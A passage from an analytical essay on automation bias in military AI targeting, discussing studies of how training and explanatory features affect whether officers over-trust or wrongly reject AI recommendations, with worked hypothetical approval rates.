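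If people with a little AI background follow advice more readily than people with none, as that curve suggests, a short course could make reviewers less careful. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not teach anyone. Enthusiasm for AI may not help either. In the experiment with faces, people with more favourable views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when the guidance supposedly came from an AI. Those who received human guidance showed no such relationship. The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

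Warnings can also make people distrust correct advice. The Australian cadets knew that labels might be wrong and apparently ignored the correct ones too. An army should therefore check whether training improves reviewers' judgment or only makes them more suspicious. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 wrong nominations and 360 right ones. Before training, the reviewer rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. Afterwards, the reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. The difference *d* − *f* rises only from 0.47 to 0.50, because the reviewer has mostly become stricter.

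Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military today. This is a fair reading of the evidence. An army could find out whether such training works by assigning soldiers at random to different courses and testing them some months later. One course might teach how AI fails, and another might give extra practice at the task itself. In the nine-country experiment, people who were better at recognising aircraft changed their answers less often, so teaching ordinary target recognition may be as useful as teaching about AI.

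### Explanations

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory features made Israeli personnel less averse to the AI and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about its recommendations. One commenter on Schneier's page describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike. This is promising because it gives an officer something specific to check. But greater willingness to approve is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals are right.

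In a hypothetical example, officers without explanations approve 60% of an AI's sound recommendations and 30% of its unsound ones. With one kind of explanation, the rates are 80% and 30%. With another, they are 80% and 50%. Both explanations reduce aversion to sound recommendations by the same amount, but only the first helps officers tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. The second makes the software more persuasive, raising approval of both by 20 percentage points.

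Research outside the military suggests this risk is real. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The source data can also mislead by omission. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's page, pointed out that an analyst who sees some inputs cannot tell whether the system has withheld others. A display might list three calls between a man and a militant but omit that the man is the militant's doctor.

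Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only when someone asks for it. Such measures reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone game chose an answer before the robot gave its own, and they still abandoned it in most disagreements. Deciding first may help only when people can then recheck the evidence, for example by replaying the video or opening the original intelligence report.
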